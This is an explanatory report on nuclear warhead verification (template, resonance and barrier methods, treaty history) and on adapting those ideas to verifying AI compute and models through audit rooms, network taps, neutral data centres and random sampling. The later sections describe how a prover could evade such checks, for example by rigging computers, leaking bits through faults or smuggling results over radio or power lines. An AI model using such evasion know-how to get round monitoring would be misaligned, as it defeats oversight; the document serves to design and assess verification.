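Philippe, Goldston and colleagues (2016), in *A physical zero-knowledge object-comparison system for nuclear warhead verification*, extend the calculation to n objects, one of which is the reference. The cheat's best plan includes presenting n − 1 fakes, with a matching preload for each. The plan works if the one honest preload happens to go to the one real warhead, which has a probability of 1/n. Otherwise there is a mismatch, which the measurement overlooks with a probability of at most β. The chance of escaping detection is therefore at most

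1/n + (1 − 1/n)β.

For ten objects and β = 0.1, this comes to 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.19. Repeating the test with new random choices reduces it further.

As with any template, the reference warhead has to be real. Princeton University's *PPPL and Princeton scientists developing novel system for verifying nuclear warheads* (2013) describes a method that doesn't require the verifier to know in advance which warhead is real. The verifier measures a large group of supposed warheads, including some it picks from deployed missiles. If all of them match and at least some of the deployed ones are real, then all are real.

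### The laboratory test

Philippe and colleagues tested the method with two-inch cubes of aluminium and steel. They arranged the cubes in a pattern that represented the reference warhead, covered them with an aluminium hood, and placed a row of seven bubble detectors behind them. The neutrons had an energy of 14 million electronvolts (MeV). The team kept each exposure to about 120 bubbles per detector, because too many bubbles would hide one another in photographs. They ran each test ten times and added the counts, which gave an N_max of 1,191.

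When the inspected pattern was the same as the reference, the totals varied around 1,191 roughly as much as chance would predict. The team then tried four fakes. Swapping the pattern from left to right, adding a steel cube and removing one produced unmistakable differences. Replacing one steel cube with aluminium was harder to detect. A genuine object would produce a deviation that large about 13 times in a thousand, and Philippe and colleagues recommend a stricter criterion or repeated tests for such cases.

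The experiment showed that the preloads work with real detectors and real noise, but it used no nuclear material, and the team viewed the objects from only one angle.

Neutrons at 14 MeV interact in much the same way with different isotopes of an element, so a prover might replace weapon-grade plutonium with a cheaper grade of the same shape without being detected. *Experimental demonstration of an isotope-sensitive warhead verification technique using nuclear resonance fluorescence* (Vavrek, Henderson and Danagoulian, 2017) argues that the original method cannot by itself distinguish weapon materials from well-chosen substitutes.

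The Princeton group addresses this by adding a beam of slower neutrons, which the detectors do not register, so that most bubbles come from fission inside the object. Glaser and Goldston simulated this by comparing an eight-centimetre plutonium ball containing 93.7 per cent plutonium-239 with one containing 81.2 per cent. *Superheated Droplet Detector Response to the Source System for Zero-Knowledge Verification* reports a step towards building the system. The new neutron source produced far fewer bubbles than the 14 MeV beam, as the method requires.

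### What a mistake would reveal

The method protects only a prover who follows the rules. If a state measures a fake with detectors that it has preloaded for a real warhead, the totals show where the two differ and may begin to reveal the real warhead's secrets. John Finney of University College London told Physics World that this was a "nice twist", since it punishes cheating. But an honest prover could also leak secrets by positioning a warhead slightly wrong.

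Glaser and colleagues suggest that the prover could shuffle the detectors before the verifier reads them, so that the verifier might learn that the objects differ a little, but not where. Glaser and Goldston propose two further safeguards. In one, the two sides photograph the detectors without developing the film, which commits them to the result, and the prover then checks the detectors in private before releasing them. In the other, the two sides divide the detectors, and the prover examines its own share first and releases the rest only if it finds nothing sensitive. Both safeguards stop the prover from altering the result, but a prover could still refuse to release a bad one and blame faulty equipment, so the two sides would need a rule for that case.

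Information could also leak through the detectors. If the verifier could distinguish old bubbles from new ones, it could read the preload. Neutrons also make the detectors slightly radioactive, and Philippe and colleagues assume that the verifier has no chance to measure this. They also identify a leak that builds up over many inspections. The prover works out the preloads from earlier measurements of a warhead, so any random error in those measurements is repeated in every inspection and could eventually reveal something about the warhead. The prover can reduce this error by taking more measurements in advance.

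After the 2016 test, Princeton University (2016) listed some larger questions as unresolved, including how to obtain and confirm the reference warhead, how to guard the preloaded detectors in a way both sides accept, and how to aim a neutron beam safely at a real weapon.

### Masking the measurement with a foil

Kemp, Danagoulian and colleagues at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) took a different approach. *Physical cryptographic verification of nuclear warheads* (2016) proposed hiding the measurement behind a piece of material that only the prover knows. The approach makes it easier to distinguish isotopes but gives the verifier more data.

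The method uses nuclear resonance fluorescence, in which the nuclei of each isotope absorb gamma rays at a few precise energies and then re-emit them. A gamma-ray beam with a broad range of energies first passes through the warhead, whose isotopes remove some of the rays at their characteristic energies. The beam then hits a foil that contains the same isotopes in secret amounts. The foil absorbs and re-emits some of the remaining gamma rays, and detectors shielded from the warhead record the gamma rays from the foil.

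In a simplified form of the model that Vavrek and colleagues use, the height of a peak is

S ≈ k · e^(−μD) · f(X),

where D is the thickness of the isotope in the warhead, X is its thickness in the foil, μ describes how strongly the isotope absorbs, and k covers the beam and detectors. The verifier measures S but doesn't know X. A thick object with a thick foil can produce the same peak as a thinner object with a thinner foil, so the peak alone does not reveal D. But if the same foil stays in place for the reference warhead and the inspected one, any real change in the peak has to come from the object. The two sides can guard the foil together to make sure that nobody replaces it.

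Vavrek and colleagues tested this with plates of depleted uranium between layers of plastic that stood in for explosives. They made the fakes by replacing the uranium with lead of almost exactly the same mass per unit area, so an ordinary X-ray image would probably not show the substitution. They divided the difference between the uranium peaks by its uncertainty and set the alarm at three standard deviations.

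The three fakes made entirely with lead differed from the reference by 7.9, 9.8 and 10.7 standard deviations. A fake that kept half its uranium differed by 4.6. A genuine object measured a day after the reference differed by 1.7, mainly because the beam had changed, and did not set off the alarm. Measuring each object took about an hour.

Real warheads would take much longer to measure on the same equipment, because they are thicker and the useful peaks of uranium-235 and plutonium-239 are two to five times weaker. Vavrek and colleagues estimate that a dedicated facility with a far stronger beam and 30 detectors would cost about $5 million. It could check one orientation of a uranium design in 15 to 20 minutes, and one orientation of the hardest plutonium design in about five hours.

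The verifier also sees a full spectrum, so Vavrek and colleagues accept that their method is not zero-knowledge. One peak has too many unknowns to solve for D, but several peaks from the same isotope might give the verifier enough equations. They propose placing extra plates of warhead material, of secret thickness, in front of the warhead. The verifier could then estimate only the combined thickness, which is an upper limit on the warhead's own. This seems to address the problem well, but the experiment did not include the plates because they would have weakened the beam. Vavrek and colleagues also call for a thorough study of whether the smooth background beneath the peaks reveals anything secret.

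The verifier has to view each object from several random angles, because a fake might have the right thickness along only one line, but many views together might reveal the object's design. In the MIT method, each view gives a single reading per energy instead of an image. Fichtlscherer, Kemp and Brandt (2026), in *Reconstructions of Single Pixel X-Ray Transforms with Applications in Nuclear-Disarmament Verification*, reconstructed the layers of simple round objects from 1,030 simulated readings with 1 per cent noise. They left out the foil and assumed that the object was perfectly symmetrical with a known centre, so they did not break the full method. But their result is a good reason to limit the number of views. The prover can also change the foil for each angle, which gives the verifier a new unknown every time.

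### From gamma rays to slow neutrons

Slow neutrons can also identify isotopes, since uranium and plutonium absorb them strongly at particular energies. Hecla and Danagoulian (2017), in *Nuclear Disarmament Verification via Resonant Phenomena*, simulated a test based on this absorption with a "reciprocal mask", a block shaped so that the pit and the mask together have the same total thickness everywhere. MIT's *For Nuclear Weapons Reduction, a Way to Verify Without Revealing* (2018) compares the mask to a photographic negative, because a genuine pit cancels it out and gives a blank image. The verifier could still work out an upper limit on the pit's mass, but the prover can make the mask thick enough for that limit to be useless.

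The mask has to line up precisely with the pit, a weakness that Fichtlscherer and colleagues point out. Engel and Danagoulian (2019), in *A physically cryptographic warhead verification system using neutron induced nuclear resonances*, replaced the mask with flat plates and a single detector. They had no plutonium, so they used a cylinder of 90 per cent molybdenum and 10 per cent tungsten to represent its two main isotopes. The system took about five minutes per object and rejected cylinders with the wrong proportions of the two metals. A box with the right thickness along the beam passed when it faced the detector directly, but failed at 45 and 90 degrees.

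Explosives block slow neutrons, and Engel and Danagoulian estimate that those in a Soviet design would weaken the beam about a thousandfold. Their method therefore assumes that the owner has removed the pit from the warhead while both sides watched. They have not yet proved that no other mixture of elements could imitate plutonium or uranium.

These neutron systems recorded the spectrum on a computer, which again requires trusting the electronics. In *Warhead Verification with Neutron Beams and an Analog Information Barrier*, Kowitt, Moore and colleagues (2026) replaced the computer with a circuit of about 500 simple parts, each large enough for either side to examine. Only 15 of the parts handle the raw signal. The circuit counts neutrons that arrive in two short time windows, one corresponding to an energy that uranium-235 absorbs and the other to an energy that it doesn't. The result is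 the ratio of the two counts.

Kowitt and colleagues measured real uranium behind a masking foil. Highly enriched uranium gave a ratio of 0.372 ± 0.008 and depleted uranium gave 0.482 ± 0.016, a difference of about six standard deviations. Two measurements of the enriched uranium on different days agreed. These were the easiest grades to distinguish, since one was 91.7 per cent uranium-235 and the other had almost none. The team hasn't yet tested the circuit on plutonium, realistic shapes or rotated objects.

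The circuit is still an information barrier, though a much simpler one than TRIS. Someone could hide a doctored part in it, and the detector, cables and neutron source need checking too. Kowitt and colleagues suggest that the verifier supply n copies of the equipment and the prover take apart all but two, which limits the chance of missing a malicious substitution to 2/[n(n − 1)]. With ten copies, that is about 2 per cent.

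### Tracking warheads with committed records

All these methods check objects already brought to the inspectors, so a verifier can't use them to learn how many warheads a state owns or where it keeps them. In *Cryptographic Data Exchange for Nuclear Warheads*, Perry and Zhukov (2025) propose a way to check a state's records without reading them.

Each warhead has a "passport", a chain of commitments that covers its whole life. When the state moves, inspects or dismantles the warhead, it adds an entry to its secret database and sends the other side a commitment to that entry. Each commitment depends on the earlier ones, so the state can't rewrite the history. The state also sends a short zero-knowledge proof that the change follows the treaty's rules, for example that the warhead has not gone to a forbidden location. From time to time, the other side can challenge the state to open selected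 entries. The system combines American and Russian hash functions and stays secure as long as at least one of them is secure.

The basic idea appeared in a 2005 report from the US National Academies, which suggested that states could exchange hashed declarations of their stockpiles and reveal them gradually. The James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies proposed the passport system in 2021 and demonstrated a prototype to the US State Department in 2023. Perry and Zhukov have published working code.

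The proofs concern entries in a database, so they are only as reliable as those entries. Perry and Zhukov argue that the United States and Russia have strong reasons to keep their internal records accurate. Errors could lead to lost or stolen weapons, and foreign intelligence might notice false records. This argument is persuasive for a whole arsenal, but less so for a few hidden warheads, which a state could keep on a separate list.

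The proofs also cannot show what is inside a container. If a state registers a fake as a warhead and moves it according to the rules, every proof will pass. The verifier still has to measure the object to find out whether it is real.

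## Why has warhead authentication not entered a treaty?

No treaty has yet used radiation measurements behind an information barrier to confirm that an object is a warhead, according to *Negotiating Nuclear Verification* (Mayhew, Bernstein and colleagues, 2026), which describes the available systems as "somewhat mature". *Nuclear Arms Control* (2023), a report from GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, adds that no earlier strategic arms agreement provided for measuring weapons directly. The main agreements between Washington and Moscow relied on simpler checks.

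| Agreement | What it limited | How the two sides checked it |
|---|---|---|
| SALT I (1972) | New launchers for intercontinental missiles | Satellites and other intelligence |
| INF (1987) | All ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500–5,500 km | Satellites, inspections of missile bases and destruction sites |
| START (1991) | 1,600 missiles and bombers, 6,000 warheads | Satellites, data exchanges, inspections, permanent monitoring of missile plants |
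| SORT (2002) | 1,700–2,200 warheads | No measures of its own |
| New START (2010) | 700 deployed missiles and bombers, 1,550 warheads | Satellites, data exchanges, up to 18 inspections a year |

New START inspectors counted warheads without measuring them. A team could choose a base at short notice, receive a list of the warheads on each missile there, and pick one missile to check. The host covered the warheads, and the team counted the bumps under the cover. If there were more bumps than declared warheads, the host could ask the team to confirm with a neutron detector that the extra object was not nuclear. Each bomber counted as one warhead, however many it could carry.

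This suited the treaties' purpose. Mayhew and colleagues explain that negotiators mainly wanted to prevent a surprise first strike, which stored warheads cannot take part in. The checks also seem to have worked. Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, finds no known major failure in the inspection systems of INF, START and New START.

But New START did not cover the thousands of strategic warheads the two countries keep in storage, or Russia's shorter-range nuclear weapons, which may number up to 2,000. A treaty limiting those would have to deal with the warheads themselves.

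### After New START

New START's inspections stopped well before the treaty expired in February 2026. Russia suspended its participation in February 2023, and the United States responded by ending its own verification measures. *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started 'Yesterday'* (DeCamp, 2026) reports that Vladimir Putin had offered to keep the treaty's limits for another year, but Moscow says it never received an answer. US officials have denied reports of an informal agreement to respect the limits. As of late September 2026, there was no sign that either side had deployed extra warheads or launchers.

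Both countries can still watch each other with satellites, but the treaty's ban on hiding missiles from those satellites has lapsed too. No agreement now gives either country the right to inspect the other's missile bases.

On 19 November 2026, the presidents of the United States, Russia and China met in Shenzhen and announced a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. Their statement set out no steps towards limiting arsenals (Arms Control Association, *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction*, 2026) and gave no timetable (The Korea Times, *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit*, 2026). The United States wants any new treaty to include China. But China has just over 600 warheads, while the United States and Russia are each believed to have more than 5,000 (The Brandon Sun, *Trump, Xi and Putin hold rare 3-way talks on nuclear risks*, 2026).

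For now, work on verification continues among experts. UNIDIR's *Exploring verification pathways* (2026) announces that a panel on disarmament verification will present six policy memos in Geneva on 10 December. The UN General Assembly has asked for a separate group of technical experts, which should start work in 2027.

### Proving that a machine has no hidden function

In Princeton Engineering's *Vintage Apple computer system* (2019), the physicist Alexander Glaser explains that a verifier might distrust a green light because a weapon's owner who supplies the equipment and runs the inspection site can rig it to show green on demand, and tests may not expose this. Kütt and Glaser write in *Vintage electronics for trusted radiation measurements and verified dismantlement of nuclear weapons* (2019) that it has proved difficult to show that earlier prototypes had no hidden switches or side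 channels (unintended routes for information to escape). They conclude that almost thirty years of research had produced no viable and widely accepted system.

The two countries did agree on simpler equipment. Sandia Lab News reports that Russian specialists spent 30 days inspecting new American detection equipment for New START, as the treaty's approval process required. But the New START detector only had to show that an object was not nuclear. Its reading contained no information about a warhead's design, so both sides could look at it and the detector didn't need a barrier.

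Equipment for measuring real warheads was much less advanced when GAO reviewed it in 2023. The newest version of TRIS, the template system from Sandia, was at a medium level of maturity, and a new system for measuring the mass of plutonium and uranium was at a low one. The new TRIS encrypts its measurements and leaves the key with the prover. This helps protect the prover's secrets, but it does not assure the verifier that the machine's results are genuine.

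The prover also has to believe the measurement is safe. Officials and laboratory staff told GAO that it would be hard to convince Russia that the equipment could not affect a weapon's explosives or electronics. American laboratories tested this on US weapons at Pantex between 2011 and 2018, and their staff said the tests taught them how difficult it would be to reassure another country.

### Equipment that both sides might trust

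Kütt and Glaser's solution was a prototype built around the 6502, a simple 1970s processor used in early home computers such as the Apple IIe. A simpler chip has fewer places to hide something, and the 6502's makers had no reason to rig it for a warhead inspection decades later. Its limited computing power need not be a problem, since the template that Glaser and colleagues made from a plutonium ball contains only 12 numbers.

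This is the most direct attempt so far to deal with hidden functions in the processor. However, the verifier would still have to check the detector and the rest of the circuit, and make sure the chip is an old 6502 and not a modern imitation.

Another Princeton project, the IBX, is an open-source information barrier. *Disarmament Hacking 2.0* (2021) describes a device with as few components as possible, which compares a low-resolution gamma spectrum with a template. Its designers wanted a cheap platform on which different groups could test ideas and compare results. They did not intend it to be directly suitable for measuring secret objects in front of inspectors.

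Sandia tried to make a barrier that could run on commercial equipment, which would shorten development. Padilla and colleagues used machine learning to analyze data from common gamma detectors, and their software identified weapon-grade nuclear material with over 90 per cent accuracy. That is useful for a prototype, but a treaty would need far fewer errors. If the software wrongly rejected even 5 per cent of genuine warheads, a check of 1,550 warheads would produce about 78 false alarms. Like earlier systems, the software detects weapon-grade material, which is not necessarily a warhead, and runs on commercial computers, which are hard to authenticate.

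### Finding the first genuine warhead

Even a trustworthy template system needs a reference warhead that the verifier has good reason to believe is genuine. Mayhew and colleagues suggest choosing the reference at random from a declared stockpile. This works well if the stockpile contains only a few fakes. But if a state had filled a depot with identical fakes, the inspectors would probably choose one of them as the reference, and the real warheads would then fail the comparison.

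Yan and Glaser suggest choosing a warhead from a deployed missile, which is safer. New START came close to making this possible. Inspectors gave 32 hours' notice before entering the country and named the base only after they arrived. The host then had at most 24 hours to take them there. The inspectors could choose any missile at the base, but they never saw or touched a warhead.

A new treaty would have to restore that access and let inspectors follow the chosen warhead from the missile to the measuring equipment, so that the prover could not swap it on the way.

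Attribute systems avoid this problem because they don't need a reference warhead, but they are a weaker test.

### Keeping track of a warhead between checks

A measurement shows only what was in the container at the time. To rely on it later, the verifier needs a chain of custody, meaning continuous evidence that nobody has opened or swapped the container. Inspectors can use seals, identifying tags and cameras for this, and the United States and Russia have already used seals under New START.

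Warheads are harder to track than missiles, however. They are small enough to be difficult to see from space, and Russia moves them often. GAO cites an estimate that Russia has 46 storage sites, far more than the United States, and a study that found Russia transports warheads in ways that look like ordinary road and rail traffic. American inspectors might therefore have to visit many more places than Russian inspectors, and Russia could object that it faced an unfair share of the inspections.

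Dismantlement is also hard to verify. Laboratory staff told GAO they doubted that either country would ever let the other's inspectors into its weapons research and production facilities. If a sealed warhead goes into a closed building and containers of parts come out, the verifier has to establish that the parts came from that warhead. American laboratories are studying ways to do this, but GAO rated the maturity of the relevant techniques as low.

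Some proposals, such as the warhead passports described earlier, make custody the main check and leave out the measurement.

### False alarms and cheating

Any detector will sometimes reject a genuine warhead. In the plutonium-ball test, the threshold was set so that a genuine object should fail about once in a thousand measurements. If inspectors measured 1,550 genuine warheads at that rate, the chance of at least one false alarm would be

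1 − 0.999^1,550 ≈ 0.79,

or 79 per cent.

If a genuine warhead failed by chance, measuring it again would usually show this, since only about one genuine warhead in a million would fail twice by chance. But a second measurement would not help if the detector was faulty or if the warhead differed slightly from the reference, perhaps because of its age. The barrier would also hide the spectrum that might explain the failure. The verifier would see the same red light whether an honest prover had a faulty detector or a dishonest one had a fake warhead, and either prover could blame the equipment.

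Past treaties set up joint commissions to resolve suspicions. The INF treaty's commission could not settle the two sides' accusations against each other, and the treaty collapsed in 2019. Mayhew and colleagues conclude that such disputes become much harder to resolve once they are public. A red light from a failed authentication test would give a commission very little evidence, so the two sides would need to agree in advance on what happens next.

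### Technology or politics?

The Trilateral Initiative is the best test of which obstacle matters more, because the United States, Russia and the IAEA all helped develop a system. Mayhew and colleagues attribute the initiative's end in 2002 mainly to a loss of political momentum, but also mention unresolved questions about authenticating the equipment. Technical progress was still possible, since Russian engineers went on to demonstrate AVNG in 2009, but by then there was no agreement under which anyone could use it.

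Other decisions from the same period also suggest political causes. The United States and Russia signed SORT in 2002 without any verification provisions of its own. Cliff and colleagues contrast this with a common assumption, dating from the early 1960s, that verification would become stricter as arsenals shrank. Arsenals did shrink, but the demand for verification rose and fell from treaty to treaty. In 2009 the two countries chose to negotiate New START instead of extending START, mainly because START's inspections cost too much. They also left out shorter-range weapons. The US Secretary of State said that including them would have made the negotiations much longer.

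American research funding has been just as uneven. The office responsible for early research on verification technology spent $9.1 million on it in 2018, nothing in 2020 and $18.3 million in 2022. Officials told GAO that they could not fully develop a technology for a treaty until negotiators had decided how to use it. But negotiators are unlikely to rely on equipment that isn't ready.

Politics therefore seems to explain better than technical problems why past treaties left out warhead authentication. None of the treaties required a state to prove that a particular object was a warhead, so negotiators never had to decide whether an information barrier was good enough. The technical problems would matter more in a future treaty that covered stored warheads, especially if it also made deep cuts. Mayhew and colleagues note that hiding 10 per cent of an arsenal matters far more when the limit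 is 100 warheads than when it is 4,000.

Some expect nuclear-armed states to accept the tracking of declared warheads more readily than direct measurement, because tracking carries less risk of exposing a design. If so, the first treaty to limit stored warheads may track them without authenticating them.

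## How have these lessons been carried over to AI models?

AI researchers have borrowed from nuclear arms control in two ways. They would monitor a whole country by tracking its AI chips, much as inspectors track uranium and plutonium, because chips, like these materials, are hard to make and have both peaceful and dangerous uses. They would also check a single model while keeping it secret, as inspectors do with a warhead.

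Baker's 2023 case study focuses mainly on chips, considering rules on training large models with monitoring features built into the chips. It concludes that enough preparation would reduce the main foreseeable problems to a level that nuclear inspectors have already coped with. For example, a state may not want to reveal where its data centres are, but nearly all states have disclosed the locations of their nuclear energy sites, and the United States and the Soviet Union even told each other where their nuclear weapon bases were.

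Baker recommends developing affordable ways to check chips without exposing the data on them. Baker also recommends that states set up a limited inspection system early, because the strongest nuclear systems all grew out of weaker ones. Washington and Moscow, for instance, inspected intermediate-range missiles before they allowed inspections of long-range ones. The study adds that governments in 2023 gave AI security a fairly low priority, so they were probably less willing to accept costly checks than they had been for nuclear weapons.

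This history is more reassuring about verifying chips than about verifying models, because inspectors have counted missiles and tracked nuclear material for decades but have never authenticated a warhead under a treaty.

In a broader assessment two years later, Baker and colleagues identified six largely independent sources of evidence: security features in AI chips, devices that intercept the traffic between chips, sensors such as power meters, whistleblowers, interviews with staff, and intelligence agencies. The three that rely on people need little new technology, but it is unclear how well they would work. A state could probably get around the three technical sources until engineers solve a long list of problems.

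### Counterparts for templates, attributes and barriers

The methods for checking a warhead have fairly close equivalents for a model.

| Task | Warheads | AI models |
|---|---|---|
| Recognise a declared object | Template: a stored measurement of a reference warhead | Commitment to a copy of the weights |
| Test a property | Attribute, such as a minimum mass of plutonium | Test score above or below a threshold |
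| Check the object without revealing it | Information barrier | Audit room: guarded, isolated computers that release only an agreed verdict |
| Start from a genuine object | Find a real warhead to use as the reference | Find out which weights the developer really uses |

The main weakness carries over too. Just as a reference warhead could be a fake, a developer could commit to the weights of a harmless model prepared for the inspection.

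Yan and Glaser's remedy was to take the reference warhead from a deployed missile. The closest equivalent for AI is to take answers a model has given to real users and check which weights produced them.

### Where the comparison fails

Weights are easier to compare than warheads. Two real warheads of the same type differ slightly, whereas a hash shows whether two files of weights are identical.

Model weights are harder to control than nuclear warheads because a developer can copy them. Dismantling a warhead leaves a state with one fewer, but a developer who deletes a model in front of inspectors may still have a copy on another disk. Uranium and plutonium are also unusually easy to track because they are rare and emit radiation, whereas a file of weights emits nothing a detector could find.

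Models also change much faster than warheads. A sealed warhead will be nearly the same next month, but a developer can swap a model's weights or change its standing instructions in minutes. A verifier can therefore infer little from one check about what the model will be doing an hour later. New START relied on occasional inspections, whereas designs for AI depend on continuous automatic checks.

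A verifier of AI models also needs more complicated answers than a nuclear inspector does. A green light is enough to report that a container holds plutonium. But a treaty on AI might forbid using models for fraud or covert influence campaigns, and a person or a machine has to read a model's output to judge whether it breaks such a rule.

Verifying an AI model can require much more complex equipment than verifying a warhead. A 1970s processor is powerful enough to compare warhead templates, but an audit room may have to run a large AI model, which takes some of the most complex chips in the world. Rival states that could not agree on a trusted device for comparing templates are unlikely to agree on a trusted AI chip.

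### An audit room without a shared trusted chip

Cankaya accepts that conclusion in *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* and proposes a system that takes it into account. The 2026 working paper comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian organisation concerned with the dangers of advanced AI. Cankaya calls the paper a draft and asks specialists to point out its mistakes.

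Cankaya doubts that rivals can ever prove a chip free of sabotage. Researchers have shown that a manufacturer could alter a chip's behaviour by changing only the trace chemicals in its silicon, without adding circuits, and that even an electron microscope would be very unlikely to reveal the change. In Cankaya's design, each side therefore uses computers it trusts, and a verdict leaves the room only if the computers agree.

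The design assumes that the prover is a government working with all its companies to break the rules, and that the verifier is another such group trying to steal the prover's secrets. But it also assumes that both want to avoid getting caught, which makes the problem easier because a cheater has to escape detection every time.

The equipment first records what the prover's computers do:

1. A group of AI servers sits in a guarded enclosure. Its only link to the outside passes through a network tap, a device that copies the traffic.
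2. The tap hashes the traffic in slices, without distinguishing a user's question from any other data. It adds no timestamps, because the last digits of a time could carry a hidden message.
3. The hashes go to both sides. The prover computes the same hashes from its own copy of the traffic, to make sure that the tap has sent nothing else.
4. The prover keeps the traffic itself and lists what each slice contains, such as the answer to a particular request.

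The hashes commit the prover to a record that the verifier can't read. The verifier can later ask for checks on parts of it:

1. The verifier chooses some hashes at random and sends its choice through a one-way optical link into an audit room in the prover's data centre.
2. The prover supplies the matching traffic, the model's weights and the settings it used. Every item goes to at least three separate sets of computers, one trusted by the prover, one by the verifier and one by a third party.
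3. Each set checks that the traffic matches the hashes. It then runs the model again to see whether the declared weights produce the recorded answer.
4. Each set decides whether the work followed the rules, for example whether the model was on an approved list.
5. If the verdicts match, the room releases the result to both sides. When nothing is wrong, the result can consist of just the hashes that the verifier chose.

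Unlike a warhead information barrier, this design has no single box that both sides must trust, and neither side has to trust the other's computers. Both sides still have to inspect the parts that carry data between the computers, but these are much simpler than a processor. For example, the splitter that copies a signal to several computers can be two strands of glass fused together, which an inspector can examine under a microscope.

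A computer powerful enough to run a large model is hard to secure, even if a state builds it for itself. Cankaya therefore gives each side a small, simple computer that makes the comparison and a fast one that does the heavy computation. The small computer sends the fast one the inputs but never the recorded answer, so if someone has tampered with the fast computer, it can't simply return that answer.

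In this arrangement, the verifier's own computers handle the prover's secrets in readable form, a risk that TRIS avoided because the prover supplied the equipment. The prover's protection now depends on the walls of the audit room and on close control of everything that leaves it. Cankaya thinks that leaking even a few bits could matter, but argues that the room could be as small as three server racks, which would make it practical to guard with extreme care.

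The prover could also rig its own computers to disagree with the others. Because all the verdicts have to match, this would stop the room from reporting a violation, but it would not produce a false pass. The treaty would have to treat repeated disagreement as suspicious in itself.

Verifying AI models has an advantage over warhead inspection because the evidence lasts. Cankaya proposes that the verifier could recheck old records with better software, so a cheating prover would have to fool future tools as well as present ones. The prover would have to store the traffic until then or be able to reproduce it exactly.

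The complete system exists only on paper. Cankaya reports that engineers have already built some of the parts, or close relatives of them.

| Part | Progress |
|---|---|
| Network taps | In commercial use. Deutsche Börse, a stock exchange operator, used 60 devices in Frankfurt to copy and timestamp its traffic |
| Taps with cross-checked hashes | Published design that still needs engineering tests |
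| Device that removes hidden signals from network traffic | Prototype on a programmable switch, but no version with fixed circuits |
| Small circuit that checks a processor's results before releasing them | Simulation and prototype |
| Audit room with three sets of computers | On paper |

Cankaya wants the equipment to cost less than 10 per cent of the hardware that it monitors, and ideally less than 1 per cent. It is better suited to monitoring models that are answering users than models in training. A few hundred chips in one enclosure can run a model for users, and little traffic has to cross the tap. Training can involve a data centre full of chips that constantly exchange huge amounts of data, so it would need either a very large enclosure or taps on much faster links.

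A prover might also try to do secret work inside the enclosure and smuggle the results out by radio or through the power lines. Cankaya doesn't expect to block such channels completely, but thinks filters, shielding and deliberate interference could make them too slow to be useful.

### How many checks are enough?

The audit room can't repeat all the work of a data centre, so the verifier relies on random samples. Suppose that a fraction p of the recorded work breaks the rules, and that the verifier checks n items. Each item is innocent with probability 1 − p, so all of them are innocent with probability (1 − p)^n. The chance of finding at least one violation is therefore

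1 − (1 − p)^n.

If 1 per cent of the work breaks the rules and the verifier makes 300 checks, this gives

1 − 0.99^300 ≈ 0.951,

or about 95 per cent. With 100 checks the chance falls to 63 per cent. If only 0.1 per cent of the work breaks the rules, 300 checks have a 26 per cent chance of finding a violation, and the verifier needs about 3,000 to reach 95 per cent.

The formula does not depend on the size of the data centre, so 300 checks are as informative about a huge site as about a small one. Cheating also becomes easier to catch the longer it continues. With 300 checks a day and a violation rate of 0.1 per cent, the chance of finding at least one violation rises to 88 per cent after a week.

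But even a low violation rate can mean many violations. Cankaya's example is a fleet of 200,000 AI chips that handles about 17 billion requests a day. If 300 checks find nothing wrong, the verifier can be 95 per cent confident that the violation rate is below about 1 per cent, which could still be as many as 170 million requests a day. Sampling therefore works well for catching a state that regularly runs a forbidden model, but it would probably miss a single conversation that helps somebody make a weapon.

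The formula also assumes that a check detects every violation it covers. That is realistic for a question such as whether the model is on an approved list, but less so for judging what a user intended. If the checks detected only half of the violations they covered, the 95 per cent in the first example would fall to 78 per cent.

### Faults, errors and leaks

A check in the audit room can fail in several ways. If the prover can't supply traffic that matches a hash, it has clearly failed the challenge. If the model gives a different answer when the computers rerun it, the prover may have lied about the weights or settings, or the equipment may have malfunctioned. If the computers reach different verdicts, any of them could be faulty or compromised.

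Warhead inspectors would face the same difficulty with a red light, but they would make far fewer measurements. If an error spoiled one check in a thousand, a verifier making 300 checks a day would get at least one false alarm on about 26 per cent of days. Treating each one as a violation would soon wreck the agreement, but if the verifier got used to ignoring them, a cheat could pass off a real violation as a malfunction.

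Cankaya wants both sides to test the system for typical errors before they rely on it, and to agree on a series of increasingly revealing investigations to establish whether a failed check was due to error or cheating. The working paper leaves the details open. This is probably the hardest part of the design to settle in advance, because a cheating prover and an honest prover with valuable secrets would both want the investigation to stop early.

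A fault can also leak information. If the verifier has rigged its own computer, the computer can read something secret and then give a deliberately wrong verdict. The room releases nothing, but the verifier learns one bit from the failed check. Cankaya proposes that the two sides agree on a limit for such faults and investigate if it is exceeded. The limit has to allow for honest errors, and how much leakage to allow remains an open question.

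### A neutral data centre

*Verification for International AI Governance*, by Harack, Trager and colleagues, proposes doing the checks in a separate building, probably in a neutral country. The prover would run its AI models in its own data centre, whose hardware both sides had inspected, and would produce commitments to the work. It would later send the encrypted data to the separate building. Computers there would confirm that the data matched the commitments, run the verifier's tests, report the results to both sides and delete the data.

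The commitments could come from network equipment, as in Cankaya's design, or from enclaves in the AI chips. Harack and colleagues suggest using both, so that a cheater would have to defeat two different systems.

A neutral site is attractive mainly because it can protect both sides' secrets. The verifier might hesitate to bring a secret test of the model's weapons knowledge into a building that the prover controls. At the neutral site, nothing would enter or leave without both sides' consent. Either side could also inspect most of the other's code before it ran, and use automated tests on any part that had to stay hidden.

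The prover, however, would have to send its most valuable data abroad. The host country could seize the building, so Harack and colleagues suggest that each side might keep the right to wipe or destroy every memory device inside. Cankaya's design keeps the data in the prover's facility and doesn't let it leave, even encrypted. A state would probably find that easier to accept for its military models, while a verifier with sensitive tests would have more reason to prefer a neutral site.

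The two proposals also differ over chips. Harack and colleagues would use enclaves to protect the data at the neutral site and have both sides inspect and monitor the hardware. But they find that nobody can check the whole structure of an advanced chip without destroying it. Cankaya's separate computers are a more convincing answer to that problem, although the verifier's computers then become a danger to the prover.

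Nobody has built such a site. Harack and colleagues think construction could begin immediately and that, with a serious effort, states could verify rules for data centres within a few years. They also warn that the security problems have no publicly known robust solution, and that experts did not believe any civilian AI data centre could withstand a sustained attack by a capable state. They regard the feasibility of neutral data centres as one of the main questions on which AI verification depends.

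Their system also can't by itself verify work in which a model uses outside tools such as the internet, because information can enter or leave through them. This is a serious gap now that AI agents routinely search the web and operate other software.

### Data centres that nobody has declared

A verifier can't use an audit room or a neutral site to check a data centre it doesn't know about, so Baker and colleagues treat the search for hidden data centres as a separate task from checking declared ones.

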